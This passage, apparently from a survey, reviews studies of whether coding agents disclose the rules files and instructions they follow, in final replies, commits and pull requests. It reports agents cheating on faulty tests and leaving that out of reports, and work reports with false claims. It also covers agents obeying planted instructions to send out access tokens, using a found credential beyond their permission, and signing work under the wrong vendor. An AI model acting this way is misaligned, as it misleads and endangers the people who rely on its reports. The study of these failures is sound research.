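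The report is useful in both cases, because the user usually knows which source is current. But it comes in the final reply, after the agent has written the code, so a user who disagrees has to ask the agent to redo the work. An agent that asked before editing would avoid this, but it would interrupt the user.

Other evidence does link reporting to behaviour. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions tasks in which the instructions conflicted with a faulty test, and recorded whether each agent cheated and whether its final report mentioned the conflict. Versions that cheated less often reported the conflict more often (rank correlation −0.74). A keyword search found mentions of the conflict in 72.8% of reports from honest runs and 18.5% of reports from runs where the agent cheated. The search missed many disclosures, and correcting for this using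 a sample raised the estimates to about 83% and 51%.

This correlation doesn't show that reporting makes an agent behave better. The same training may improve both reporting and behavior, and an agent that has cheated has a reason to leave the faulty test out of its report. Claude Code had no such reason in Xu and Wu's projects, where following the file was a defensible choice.

### One sentence with two requests

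The extra sentence changed which source took precedence and also asked for a report, so Xu and Wu's two conditions can't separate the effects of these changes. Codex CLI might have started naming conflicts because the sentence asked it to, or because a rule for handling disagreements between file and code made it look for them. Two more conditions would separate the effects, one with only the precedence rule and one with only the request to report.

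A study of a different kind of conflict suggests that the request was the main reason the assistant reported the conflict. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a preference stored in the agent's memory contradicted the instructions in a skill. The agent did not disclose the contradiction in 89.0% of 1,383 runs. Telling the agent which source took precedence raised compliance, but it also made the one model that had been reporting conflicts do so less often. On this evidence, a precedence rule alone could have made Codex CLI even less likely to report the conflict.

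The comparison is loose because that study used open models such as Llama and GPT-OSS rather than complete coding products. The models also had little opportunity to explain themselves. When they resolved the conflict by calling a tool, 98.8% of their responses contained only the tool call. A coding agent always ends with a message, where it can include a disclosure.

Agents generally know more about their work than they report, which helps explain why asking them is effective. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed agents through 37 bug-fixing tasks and wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly, while a model given only their reports answered 52.0% correctly. In one task, the agent had noticed that a password change could later cause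 a server error for certain projects, but readers could not tell from its reports when this would happen.

Those were specific questions about work already under way. A user who writes a standing request in an instruction file has to specify in advance what they will want to know. The same study compared requests for an extra summary. The measure was the share recovered of the details that a reader could not have inferred. An open-ended request raised that share only from 1.7% to 3.1%, while a request that named the kinds of information to cover raised it to 60.2%. Much of the larger gain came from length, since the targeted summaries recovered 11.0% when they had to be about as short as the open-ended ones.

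A request to report conflicts with the code is specific, which probably helped in Xu and Wu's runs. Some developers write a broader rule that makes the assistant list its active rules in each reply.

A disclosure can be too thin to use even when the user requests it. The largest group of details that readers could not recover from the reports were those mentioned without enough explanation. Merely mentioning an event made no measurable difference to how well readers answered questions about it. By analogy, "I followed AGENTS.md where it differed from the existing code" would probably satisfy Xu and Wu's judge, but the user still wouldn't know which convention to check or where the agent applied it. It would be more useful to ask for the rule, the conflicting code and the agent's choice.

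### Rules that conflict with nothing

Xu and Wu measured how often agents report a conflict, which is a narrower question than how often they report a rule. If the exchange-rate function were in a project whose AGENTS.md requires logging, and every other module already logged its outside calls, the file and the code would agree. Claude Code would then have no conflict to report, and neither would Codex CLI, even with the extra sentence, though the rule could still be the reason for the logging call.

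Reports are also short compared with the work they describe. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analysed 5,115 agent sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a report that made four claims, and reports referred to 9.4% of the actions on average. When a report covers so little, an assistant seems more likely to mention a contradiction than a rule that fits the project. Claude Code's 79 of 80 is therefore probably well above its disclosure rate for ordinary rules.

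The conventions were also harmless, and nobody had tried to hide them. In the Rules File Backdoor, by contrast, the planted text included an instruction not to mention the script. If the user's own file contains an instruction to report conflicts and a planted rule contains one to stay silent, the agent has to disobey one of them. Xu and Wu's perfect score with the extra sentence doesn't show which instruction the agent would follow.

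The experiment also doesn't show whether the difference in reporting comes from the product or the model. Claude Code and Codex CLI ran different models, and they also present instruction files differently. Running both models in one harness would separate the two effects. OpenAI's models do sometimes report conflicts. In *Criminal Career Patterns*, GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned the faulty test in 87% of its reports and Claude Opus 5 in all 60. Among honest runs, the share of reports that mentioned it rose from 54.6% for versions released before July 2026 to 87.2% for later ones. However, a faulty test interferes with finishing the task, so an agent has more reason to mention it than to mention an old naming convention.

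### An earlier study that scored only the code

Two months before Xu and Wu, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reported even stronger obedience to written rules. The researchers put ten rules in a file called STYLE.md and wrote starting code that broke either four or all ten of them. Agents then wrote a series of new functions, one at a time. In all 39 trials, the agent followed the file wherever it conflicted with the code.

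To rule out that the models were simply writing good code, Mohammadi and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the document asked for worse practices than the code used. The agents still followed the document. For instance, they stored money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors.

The study didn't record whether agents told anyone about the contradiction. A program used only the new code to classify each contested point as following the document, the existing code, both or neither. The researchers also checked whether agents had edited the document or the old code to remove the contradiction, and none had. Codex CLI's rewrites in Xu and Wu's experiment are therefore a new finding. They may have happened because adding a feature to an existing program gives an agent more reason to change old code than writing a separate function does.

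Another experiment compared three conditions, each with ten trials and more than a thousand decisions. The existing code used the better practice throughout.

| Written standard | Decisions that used the better practice |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the code | 100% |
| None | 33% |
| Asked for the worse practice | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than leaving it in place. The middle row also shows that an instruction can be *followed* without being *causal*. Agents followed the bad standard in every decision, but they would have chosen the worse practice about two thirds of the time without it, so the standard changed the outcome in roughly one decision in three. A reply that blamed the standard for every poor choice would correctly report what the agent followed but misstate the cause in most cases. Xu and Wu didn't test agents without an instruction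 file, so their study can't provide the same comparison.

This study also complicates Xu and Wu's explanation that agents obey the file because it arrives as an instruction and the code arrives as tool output. Harnesses don't load STYLE.md automatically, and the tasks told the agent to reread it, so it probably reached the model as tool output too. The agent still followed it over the code, perhaps because being told to read it gave it the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the difference between prose and code, or the sequence in which the agent read them was responsible.

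They did read the agents' closing messages in a separate test, after deleting the files that held every value the task depended on. They counted a run as blocked if the agent told the user it could not proceed.

| Model and product | Runs in which the agent reported being blocked |
|---|---|
| Opus in Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
| Fable in Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Sonnet in Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Haiku in Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
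| GPT-5 in Codex CLI | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2 in opencode | 0 of 6 |

The first four rows use the same product, but the results range from every trial to almost none. If reporting a conflict depends on the model to a similar degree, "Claude Code reports conflicts" may be true for only some of the models users can select. The test had few runs per row, and a missing value differs from a contradictory rule because the agent can't do the task properly without the value. An agent that guessed the value and said so would also not count as blocked.

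Mohammadi and colleagues propose that agents state the facts they rely on before each edit, in a log that the harness keeps. Such an entry could reveal a conflict before the agent writes any code. They caution that the log would record only what the agent claims to rely on, which someone would still have to verify. Their trial of the logging software used a prepared sequence of edits, so it doesn't show how accurately a working agent would fill in the log.

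### A planned test of asking for a list

An experiment that asked only for a report would avoid the problem with Xu and Wu's double request. In June 2026, Lulla and colleagues registered a plan for one, as part of a larger study of when Claude Code and Codex import an outside library instead of writing the code themselves. Registering a study means publishing its hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which makes it harder to change them to fit the results.

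The agents will build the same features with and without an instruction that requires them to list every new outside library in their reply. The instruction doesn't tell them which libraries to choose. The main measure is

coverage = libraries both disclosed and used ÷ libraries used

A library counts as used if the code refers to it beyond the line that imports it, and as disclosed if the agent names it accurately in its reply to the user. Suppose an agent writes the exchange-rate function with four new libraries: one to fetch web pages, one to store results, one to retry failed requests and one to handle dates. It names only the first two in its reply, so coverage is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. A session in which the agent used no new library can't be scored, because the formula would divide by zero.

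An agent could reach full coverage by naming every popular library it knows. A second measure, precision, guards against this by calculating the share of disclosed libraries that are correct. A name is correct only if the library exists in the public registry and appears in the code. If the reply in the example also named a library the agent had considered but not used, precision would be 2 ÷ 3, or 67%.

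Agents' reports need this kind of check. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. A rule that requires more disclosure could also produce more false disclosures.

Lulla and colleagues predict that coverage will stay reliably below 100% even with the instruction. This prediction is easy to meet because coverage can't exceed 100% and any omission lowers the average. If the instruction raised coverage from 55% to 97%, the prediction could still hold even though asking had solved most of the problem. The difference in coverage with and without the instruction will be more informative. The researchers plan to refine the wording in pilot runs until it consistently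 produces a list, so the result will apply to a carefully tested request and may overstate how well one written in a hurry would work.

The plan covers five projects with five stages each, in two programming languages and with two agents. That makes 100 sessions per condition, but only one for each combination. Lulla and colleagues will repeat one project five times and, if the results vary too much, run every combination three times. They will judge this variation by whether the agent makes the same decision to import a library, so its replies could vary a great deal between runs without triggering the extra sessions.

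Lulla and colleagues appear to have published no results by early December 2026. *Everything but the Software*, a November 2026 paper, still cites their work as a study protocol.

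## Four coding agents and one rules file: what their final messages mentioned

Xu and Wu gave their agents a contradiction to report, but a rule can also change new code without contradicting anything in the project, which gives the user less reason to suspect that a rule was involved. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (with a DeepSeek model) with and without a one-page rules file, and published the agents' final messages.

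The agents worked on small web services of roughly 60 to 125 lines. Claude Code worked on twenty of them, and the other agents worked mostly on the same twelve. Each agent did three tasks in a row on each service. Every service came in three versions: one with no instruction file, one with a 278-word rules file on secure coding, and one with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rule. Hidden tests checked whether the code did what each task required.

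Each agent except Gemini CLI also did 60 single-task runs that each contained a trap, such as a planted instruction or package. Dhuri's main conclusion is that a rules file works as advice, while a gate (a filter that blocks forbidden requests before they reach a service) works as a control.

### A requirement the task had not mentioned

One line of the rules file concerned *idempotency keys*. Suppose an app asks a server to make a payment and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The app can't determine whether the payment went through, and sending the request again might charge the customer twice. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) defines an idempotency key as a unique value that the client generates and the server uses to recognise a retry of the same request.

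The rule required such a key for any operation that can be retried, including payment calls. A second line required the agent to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, and a third required it to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex CLI gave the first two lines more weight than the third. It required a key on routes (the addresses where a web service accepts requests) whose tasks had not mentioned one, including a route that issues access keys to other programs.

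Codex CLI's average score on the hidden tests was 99.0% without a file, 100% with the neutral file and 67.7% with the rules file. The hidden tests never send an idempotency key, and Jena and Dalal recommend that a server return an error when a required key is missing. Codex CLI's own tests passed. With the same rules file, the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points.

Dhuri ran almost every combination of agent, service and file only once, so a lower score on a single service could be chance. But Codex CLI's score fell on six of its twelve services, and in all six it wrote that it had added the requirement. Together with the runs without the rule, this is good evidence that Codex CLI added the requirement because of the rule.

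In four of the services, more than half of the hidden tests failed after every task. Across those twelve tasks, Codex CLI claimed in eleven messages that the work was complete. Dhuri does not call these claims lies, since the agent's own tests had passed and its reading of the rules was defensible.

The first message for each of the four services did state that the route now required the key. In one, Codex CLI listed what it had built, added "Issuance requires Idempotency-Key" and reported that all 17 tests passed, though only one of the three hidden tests did. A user reading this message learns that the key is required but not where the requirement came from, and could easily think the agent had misread the request. None of the messages mentioned that the requirement went beyond the task.

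Three of the eleven messages attributed the requirement to "repository rules" or "repository instructions". Each came from a different service, so a user who read every message would have learned the source for three of the four services. For one of those three, the first message presented the requirement without explanation, and the attribution came one task later. None of the three attributions named the file or line, but in a project with one short rules file, a user could probably still find the instruction.

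Codex CLI could also have asked which reading the user wanted. It didn't ask a person for a decision in any of its 108 main tasks, while Claude Code did in 11 of 180. Together, the four agents asked five such questions without a file, nine with the neutral file and one with the rules file. The instruction to choose the strictest reading may have discouraged questions, because it gives the agent a way to settle an ambiguity alone, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

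### Twenty-one messages that named the file

Dhuri noted that 21 of the 687 messages in the scoring sheet named the rules file or the neutral file. This count was a by-product of the scoring, in which Dhuri hid which version of a service each message came from and marked the messages that revealed it.

The 3% figure (21 of 687) is not a disclosure rate, because the messages in the sheet were not sampled evenly. The sheet contained every message from the runs with traps. From the main tasks, it contained every message that an automatic search had marked for some other reason, such as a claim that tests passed, and a random fifth of the rest. About a third of the messages in the sheet came from runs without any file, where the agent had nothing to name.

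The published run counts allow a better estimate. Including repeat runs, the agents produced 720 messages, and the sheet left out only 33 of them, so the selection matters less than it first appears. The rules file was present for 240 of the 720. Depending on how many of those 240 are missing, the sheet held between 207 and 240 messages written with the rules file, and 17 of them (7% to 8%) named it. For the neutral file, the figure is about 2% (4 of 204 to 237 messages).

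Even 7% to 8% does not measure how often agents disclosed a rule they had followed, because many of the 240 tasks probably gave the agent no occasion to apply a rule, or only rules it would have satisfied anyway. *Coverage*, the measure planned in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, avoids this problem by counting only libraries that the agent used. The nearest equivalent here is the idempotency rule, where 3 of 11 messages (27%) gave the source. Those 11 messages are not a random sample, because Dhuri chose them as cases where agents claimed success while most hidden tests failed.

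The count of 21 also seems to exclude the three messages that mentioned repository rules, because they did not name the file. Adding them would raise the rules file's share to between 8% and 10%.

Another of Dhuri's scores also shows that the messages described the work far more often than what authorised it. Each message could earn one point for stating what authorised the work, one for what the agent had done and one for how it had checked the result. Of the 687 messages, 534 earned the point for what was done and 532 the point for checking, but only 37 earned the point for authorisation. Dhuri removed another 27 authorisation points that the automatic search had awarded, because the references to the task or the rules file were too weak to quote in an audit. Restoring them would raise the total to only 64.

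Agents were much better at reporting obstacles. In one trap, the approved route refused the agent's request and the documentation described a forbidden alternative. The agent stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs, and in the other run it disclosed trying the alternative. A report can hardly leave out an obstacle that kept the work from being finished, but following a rule leaves no unfinished work to explain.

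### Warnings about planted instructions and packages

In a second trap, the agent read a planted instruction to send its access token to another address while it was working. It flagged the instruction in its final message in 8 of 15 runs without a file, 9 of 15 with the rules file and 10 of 15 with the neutral file. In a third trap, a file in the repository recommended an invented package, and the agent flagged it in its final message in 5, 8 and 7 of 15 runs, respectively.

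In six of the 45 runs with a planted instruction, the agent could not have flagged it because the gate removed the text before the agent saw it. This happened in one of the five services, and only in the runs without a file and those with the rules file, where the gate was active. Without those six runs, the counts are 8 of 12, 9 of 12 and 10 of 15, so the rules file made little visible difference. The differences between agents were much larger.

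| Agent | Flagged the planted instruction | Sent the planted request, or tried to | Flagged the planted package | Added the planted package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Codex CLI | 3 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Some of the remaining runs may also have missed the planted text, because an agent doesn't open every file. Zhu and colleagues measured this effect in their own test of planted code, using a language model to judge whether the agent had raised an alert anywhere in the conversation. When the user asked Codex to install and build a project, it raised an alert in 30.9% of all runs and in 35.7% of runs where it had read the planted file. When the user asked it to run the tests, the rates were 8.2% and 11.3%. Unread files therefore lower the alert rate somewhat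 but explain little of the difference between the two tasks.

Most of the 27 flags in Dhuri's study concerned instructions that the agent did not follow. Agents sent the planted request, or tried to, in only six runs, so at least 21 of the flags were warnings, which don't count towards a disclosure rate. The rate depends on those six runs. Five of them were OpenCode's, and OpenCode flagged the instruction in every run that contained it, so agents disclosed the instruction in at least five of the six. This is better than in Lee and colleagues' tests, where about half of the successful attacks were covert, but five runs by one agent are very little evidence.

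Dhuri reproduces one of these messages. OpenCode reported that it had sent the token, and explained that the documentation presented this as a harmless registration step although it passed the token to an additional address. OpenCode wrote that it had complied because the address belonged to the local service it was already using. A user could act on such a message because it identifies the action, the source and the problem, but it arrived after OpenCode had sent the token.

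In the run where Codex CLI added the planted package, its final message was less useful. According to the message, both requested functions were implemented, and Codex CLI's tests failed because the package was missing. The user would learn that the code depended on the package, but not that there was any reason to distrust the package.

### A found credential

The last trap involved a credential rather than an instruction. The token supplied for the job did not work, and a more powerful one was in a file that the task didn't require. OpenCode used the found token in nine runs, all five without a rules file and four of the five with the neutral rules file. Its final message didn't mention this in three of the nine. Dhuri had turned off permission prompts, which many coding agents show to request approval before a risky step, so the final message mattered more here than it might in supervised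 use.

For this trap, the rules file contained an extra line forbidding the agent to use credentials it had not been given for the task. With that line, OpenCode tried the found token in only one run out of five. The gate blocked the attempt, and OpenCode reported it, along with a further requirement that it attributed to AGENTS.md. In the other four runs, Dhuri's search found no mention of the token. The rule probably changed what OpenCode did in most of those runs, but OpenCode didn't tell the user. The diff doesn't show actions that a rule prevented either, so the user would have to compare runs with and without the rule to notice its effect.

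### What text matching missed

Dhuri first searched the messages automatically for phrases that signal a flag, then checked the hits by hand. Because many messages used different wording, Dhuri ran a broader search and read those results too. The first search had found only 16 of the 27 flags for planted instructions. It had found 7 of the 28 requests for confirmation before a destructive action, mostly because it missed the phrase "decision needed from a person".

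| Messages, out of 15 runs each | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged the planted instruction, first search | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Same, after reading | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Flagged the planted package, first search | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Same, after reading | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Asked for confirmation, first search | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Same, after reading | 11 | 8 | 9 |

The errors were large enough to change the conclusion. On the first search alone, agents with the rules file seemed the least likely to flag a planted instruction, and agents with no file seemed the most likely to flag a planted package. Reading the messages removed both patterns. The search also produced false positives, which made up four of its 16 hits for the planted package. In three of these, the message named the package because the agent had tried and failed to install it, but gave no warning about it.

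Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, found a similar problem in reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer. The study measured how often traces acknowledged that a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer, using 10,276 traces where this had happened. Matching text patterns alone gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding language models to judge the traces that matched no pattern raised it to 82.6%, while a separate model that classified whether the trace treated the hint as a reason gave 69.7%. The models' ranking also changed with the method, and one fell from first place to seventh. A search for "AGENTS.md" in final messages would similarly miss acknowledgments worded differently, such as "per repository rules", and would count messages that merely list AGENTS.md among the files the agent had read.

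Dhuri's corrected figures are still minimums, because nobody checked for flags in the messages that neither search had picked out. Twelve of those messages came from runs with the planted instruction, two from Claude Code and ten from Codex CLI. Codex CLI's 3 of 13 is therefore the least certain figure in the study, since the agent may have given warnings in words that neither search covered.

Another comparison does suggest that Codex tells users less. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, had users insist on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, and Claude Code never did. Parikh also scored replies with fixed lists of phrases, so unusual wording could have affected this result too. The product around the model also made a difference. With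 Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini CLI went along without mentioning the contradiction in half of its six replies, and OpenCode did so every time. Dhuri ran each product with its own model, so that comparison can't separate the product's effect from the model's.

Dhuri was also the only rater, and did the later readings after learning which version of the service each message came from. Dhuri changed two verdicts from the first reading after looking at them again. The messages and scoring sheets are public, so a second reader could check the existing verdicts and count how many of the twelve unread messages contain a warning.

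## What commit messages and pull requests say about the instructions behind them

Dhuri scored final messages, which normally only the person running the session reads. A colleague who opens the project a year later has the code and the text stored with it in Git, the version-control system most projects use. A commit message has a short subject line, usually a body, and sometimes *trailers* at the end, which are structured lines such as `Signed-off-by` or `Co-authored-by`. Sites such as GitHub store pull-request descriptions separately.

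Many coding agents leave their names in commits. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, describe three ways: the agent adds itself as a co-author, appears as the commit's author, or adds a line such as "Generated by: Claude". All three name the tool but have no place for the instructions it followed.

Suppose an agent has written the exchange-rate function in the project whose AGENTS.md requires logging. The invented commit message below leaves no trace of the agent or the rule:

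```
Add exchange-rate lookup

Fetch daily rates and log each outside call.
```

The second version names the tool:

```
Add exchange-rate lookup

Fetch daily rates and log each outside call.

Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>
```

The third also names the instruction:

```
Add exchange-rate lookup

Fetch daily rates. Log each outside call, as AGENTS.md requires.

Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>
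```

If a reviewer dislikes the logging call, only the third message points them to the file. The trailer doesn't help, because it would be the same however many rules the agent had followed, if any.

Git keeps old versions of every file it tracks, so anyone who reads the third message can also look up what AGENTS.md required at the time. A personal instruction file in the user's home directory is outside the repository, so the message would have to quote the wording of any rule that came from it.

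The program that writes a commit message sometimes has little information about the change. On github.com, Copilot can suggest a message for changes made in the site's file editor, which GitHub (2025) describes as a concise summary of those changes. A model given only a diff can describe a logging call, but it can't determine which rule led to it.

### Vendor defaults

Settings largely determine whether the tool's name appears. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. A team could use Claude Code's setting to mention AGENTS.md in every commit. But a fixed line would appear whether or not the file had affected the change, so reviewers would learn little more from it than from seeing the file in the repository.

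Default settings can also put false information into the commit history. In March 2026, Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, gained a setting, initially off, that adds Copilot as a co-author of commits. It's FOSS reports that in April a Microsoft product manager proposed turning it on for everyone, and a colleague merged the change without a release note. The editor then added the co-author line even to commits written entirely without Copilot. According to Heise's *WTF*, some users deleted the line by hand but found it there again after publishing. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, an issue on the code-hosting site of the mobile-telephony standards body 3GPP, is a request to correct one such commit. Microsoft has since turned the setting off by default again.

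A line written by software is not always more reliable than one written by a model. The editor could detect that the setting was on, but it credited Copilot with work that Copilot hadn't done.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published some of Claude Code's internal source code. A spokesperson attributed this to human error in packaging the release, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *Inside Claude Code* that the code contained an "undercover mode" in which the agent commits to public repositories without leaving a signature. The security company Trend Micro describes a narrower module that stops the agent from revealing internal information, such as model codenames, when Anthropic's staff contribute to public projects.

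Anthropic's statement to Axios confirms the leak but doesn't mention this mode. The difference between the two descriptions matters to anyone reading the commit history, because a commit without codenames could still carry the usual Claude trailer, while a commit without any signature would look like a person's work. Neither description suggests that the mode is on for ordinary customers.

### What the history leaves out

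An agent's signature on a commit is good evidence that the agent helped write it. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author and co-author fields for agents' names, and a manual check of 500 matching commits found no errors. The study appeared in February, before Visual Studio Code began adding false trailers.

A missing signature is much weaker evidence than a present one. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories. They found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several signals, but only 28,154 of them (3.3%) had Claude's own account as the author. They found only 843 Codex commits, although a separate dataset lists 814,522 Codex pull requests.

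Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to *squash merging*, in which GitHub combines all the commits of a pull request into one and drops the agent's attribution. A phrase like "as AGENTS.md requires" in one of the original messages could disappear too. Codex does leave traces in branch names. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) report that in October 2025 GitHub had about 2.1 million matches for the prefix Codex gives its branches, and about 300 for its commit address.

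The gap also affects projects that have instruction files. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude's configuration files in 21,078 projects, 63.6% of which also had commits that showed Claude's involvement. In the rest, Claude may have followed the instructions without leaving a signature, or nobody may have used it after adding the files.

To test whether software could recognise agents' commits without the signatures, Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from 7.8 million commits and trained detectors on the remaining text and code. Agents had signed 5.9% of the commits in the test data. Of the commits that the best detector attributed to an agent, 33% had carried an agent's signature, more than five times the rate expected from picking at random. The rest counted as errors, but some may have been correct, because the researchers had to treat agents' unsigned commits as human.

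The detectors relied mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. A 73-word message has room to mention AGENTS.md, but the study didn't examine whether agents mention it.

People can't tell how much of a pull request AI wrote just by reading it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a media player maintainer who closed a 95-file pull request because it looked AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits carried no signature, so nothing in them could show who was right.

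### Instruction files that regulate disclosure

Projects can override the vendors' defaults, and some do so in the instruction file itself. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* is a census of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories, taken in October 2026. It found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main directory of 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. Some of these files have rules on whether the agent may reveal that AI was involved:

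| Files with rules on | Require AI attribution or disclosure | Prohibit it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit messages | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Pull-request descriptions | 5.7% | 1.9% |

The percentages are shares of the files that have any rule on the subject, so most of those files leave attribution to the vendor's default or the user's settings. The two rows cover mostly different projects, so the table doesn't show that projects are moving disclosure from the commit to the pull request. A language model decided whether each rule required or prohibited attribution, and the human review of 60 statements didn't validate those decisions.

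An instruction file can therefore affect both the code and the evidence of how it was written. If AGENTS.md requires logging and prohibits co-author lines, an agent that follows both rules will produce the first of the three commits above. A reviewer could still open AGENTS.md and find both rules, but the commit gives no reason to look there.

The files themselves give no reason for 74.0% of their directives. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies that projects wrote for human contributors. Of these, 137 (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, 13 explicitly make disclosure optional, and 131 don't address it.

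Supporters argue that disclosure warns reviewers when a contributor may not fully understand the code. It also helps with later legal checks, since a model can reproduce parts of its training data almost word for word. According to the Linux kernel's policy, attribution also helps track how AI's role in development is changing.

Opponents of trailers say they give AI companies free advertising. For that reason, the kernel's policy no longer requires contributors to name the model. The Python project Requests accepts code written with AI, but tells contributors to remove co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line".

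Neither objection applies to naming an instruction. The phrase "As AGENTS.md requires" doesn't advertise a product, and the contributor is still just as responsible for the code. A project could prohibit the trailer and still ask for commit messages to name the instruction, without contradicting itself.

So far, projects ask for other things. Hora and colleagues counted 122 requirements about what a disclosure should contain:

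| Required content | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Description of how the contributor used AI | 56 |
| Name of the agent | 40 |
| Extent of AI use | 16 |
| Model version | 9 |
| AI-generated code | 1 |

No category covers the instructions an agent followed. The closest example is from Plate, a text-editor project whose policy is to ask contributors to include prompts or session logs if possible. A prompt would show what the developer requested. The logging rule would appear only in the session log, and only if the log recorded the files the harness loaded.

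In the census, 12.9% of the files with rules on pull-request descriptions require the description to give the motivation for the change or the problem it solves. This also comes close to requiring an agent to disclose the instructions behind its code, but the agent could comply by writing that users need exchange rates, without mentioning why the function writes to a log.

### Agents that never opened the policy

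An agent has to see a disclosure rule to follow it. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) had four agents fix real issues from 49 repositories with such rules, commit each fix and write a pull-request description. They registered their analysis plan before the main experiments. In the 347 unaided runs where the relevant rule wasn't in a file that the harness loads automatically, agents opened the policy file only 12 times (3.5%).

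About 30 of the issues tested compliance with a rule requiring contributors to disclose AI assistance. A disclosure counted only if it named the agent's real vendor. Each agent first worked without help. In separate runs, AGENTS.md contained either a one-sentence reminder to comply with the project's AI policy or the text of the rule. Agents that had failed without help also received one message with the rule quoted and a request to correct the submission.

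| Agent | Without help | With a reminder | With the rule quoted | Corrected after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 18 of 19 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 12 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 18 of 19 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 of 30 | 9 of 29 | 18 of 30 | 11 of 25 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 of 30 | 4 of 29 | 6 of 30 | 17 of 23 |

The first column contains 35 truthful disclosures. These followed the rule, but most can't have come from reading the policy file, since agents opened one only 12 times in all 347 runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the unaided rates reflect what each agent does by default. The project's pull-request template may also have influenced the agents, because it sometimes asks about AI use and the researchers had copied it into the draft description.

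Quoting the rule in AGENTS.md helped three of the four agents considerably, but most projects put their AI policies elsewhere. Hora and colleagues found 228 repositories with a policy in their contribution guidelines and only 34 with one in an agent's instruction file, although their search of instruction files was narrower. A project that wants commits to name the rules behind them would probably do best to put that request in AGENTS.md too. However, naming a rule is harder than naming a vendor, so agents may do it at lower rates than those in the table.

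Some of the disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box in the template stating that no AI had been used. Yang and colleagues recommend that the harness fill in the agent's identity, which it already has. The harness couldn't fill in the reason for a logging call in the same way.

Results were worst for projects that prohibit AI contributions. No agent declined to contribute to these projects unprompted, and GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases even after a message quoting the ban.

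### Descriptions that match the diff

Even without naming a rule, a pull-request description can help reviewers by describing the change accurately. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with diffs in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Their score runs from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

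*Scope* measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change. *File types* measures whether the change includes the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. *Task type* measures whether the description's wording fits the kind of work, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a clear mismatch.

By that measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly disagreed with the diff, and the rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true share may be higher, because the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in a set of 600 pull requests that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. In the same set, 26% of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms.

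Gong and colleagues also read 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that weren't in the diff, the most common fault, and 22.0% left out significant changes. Some may have come from unfinished work rather than false reporting, since the advice to reviewers includes watching for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions of their changes were generally consistent with the diff. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents described single commits better than people did but were worse at summarising a whole pull request. If a rule shaped only one commit, the agent might therefore mention it in that commit's message but leave it out of the pull request description, which reviewers read first.

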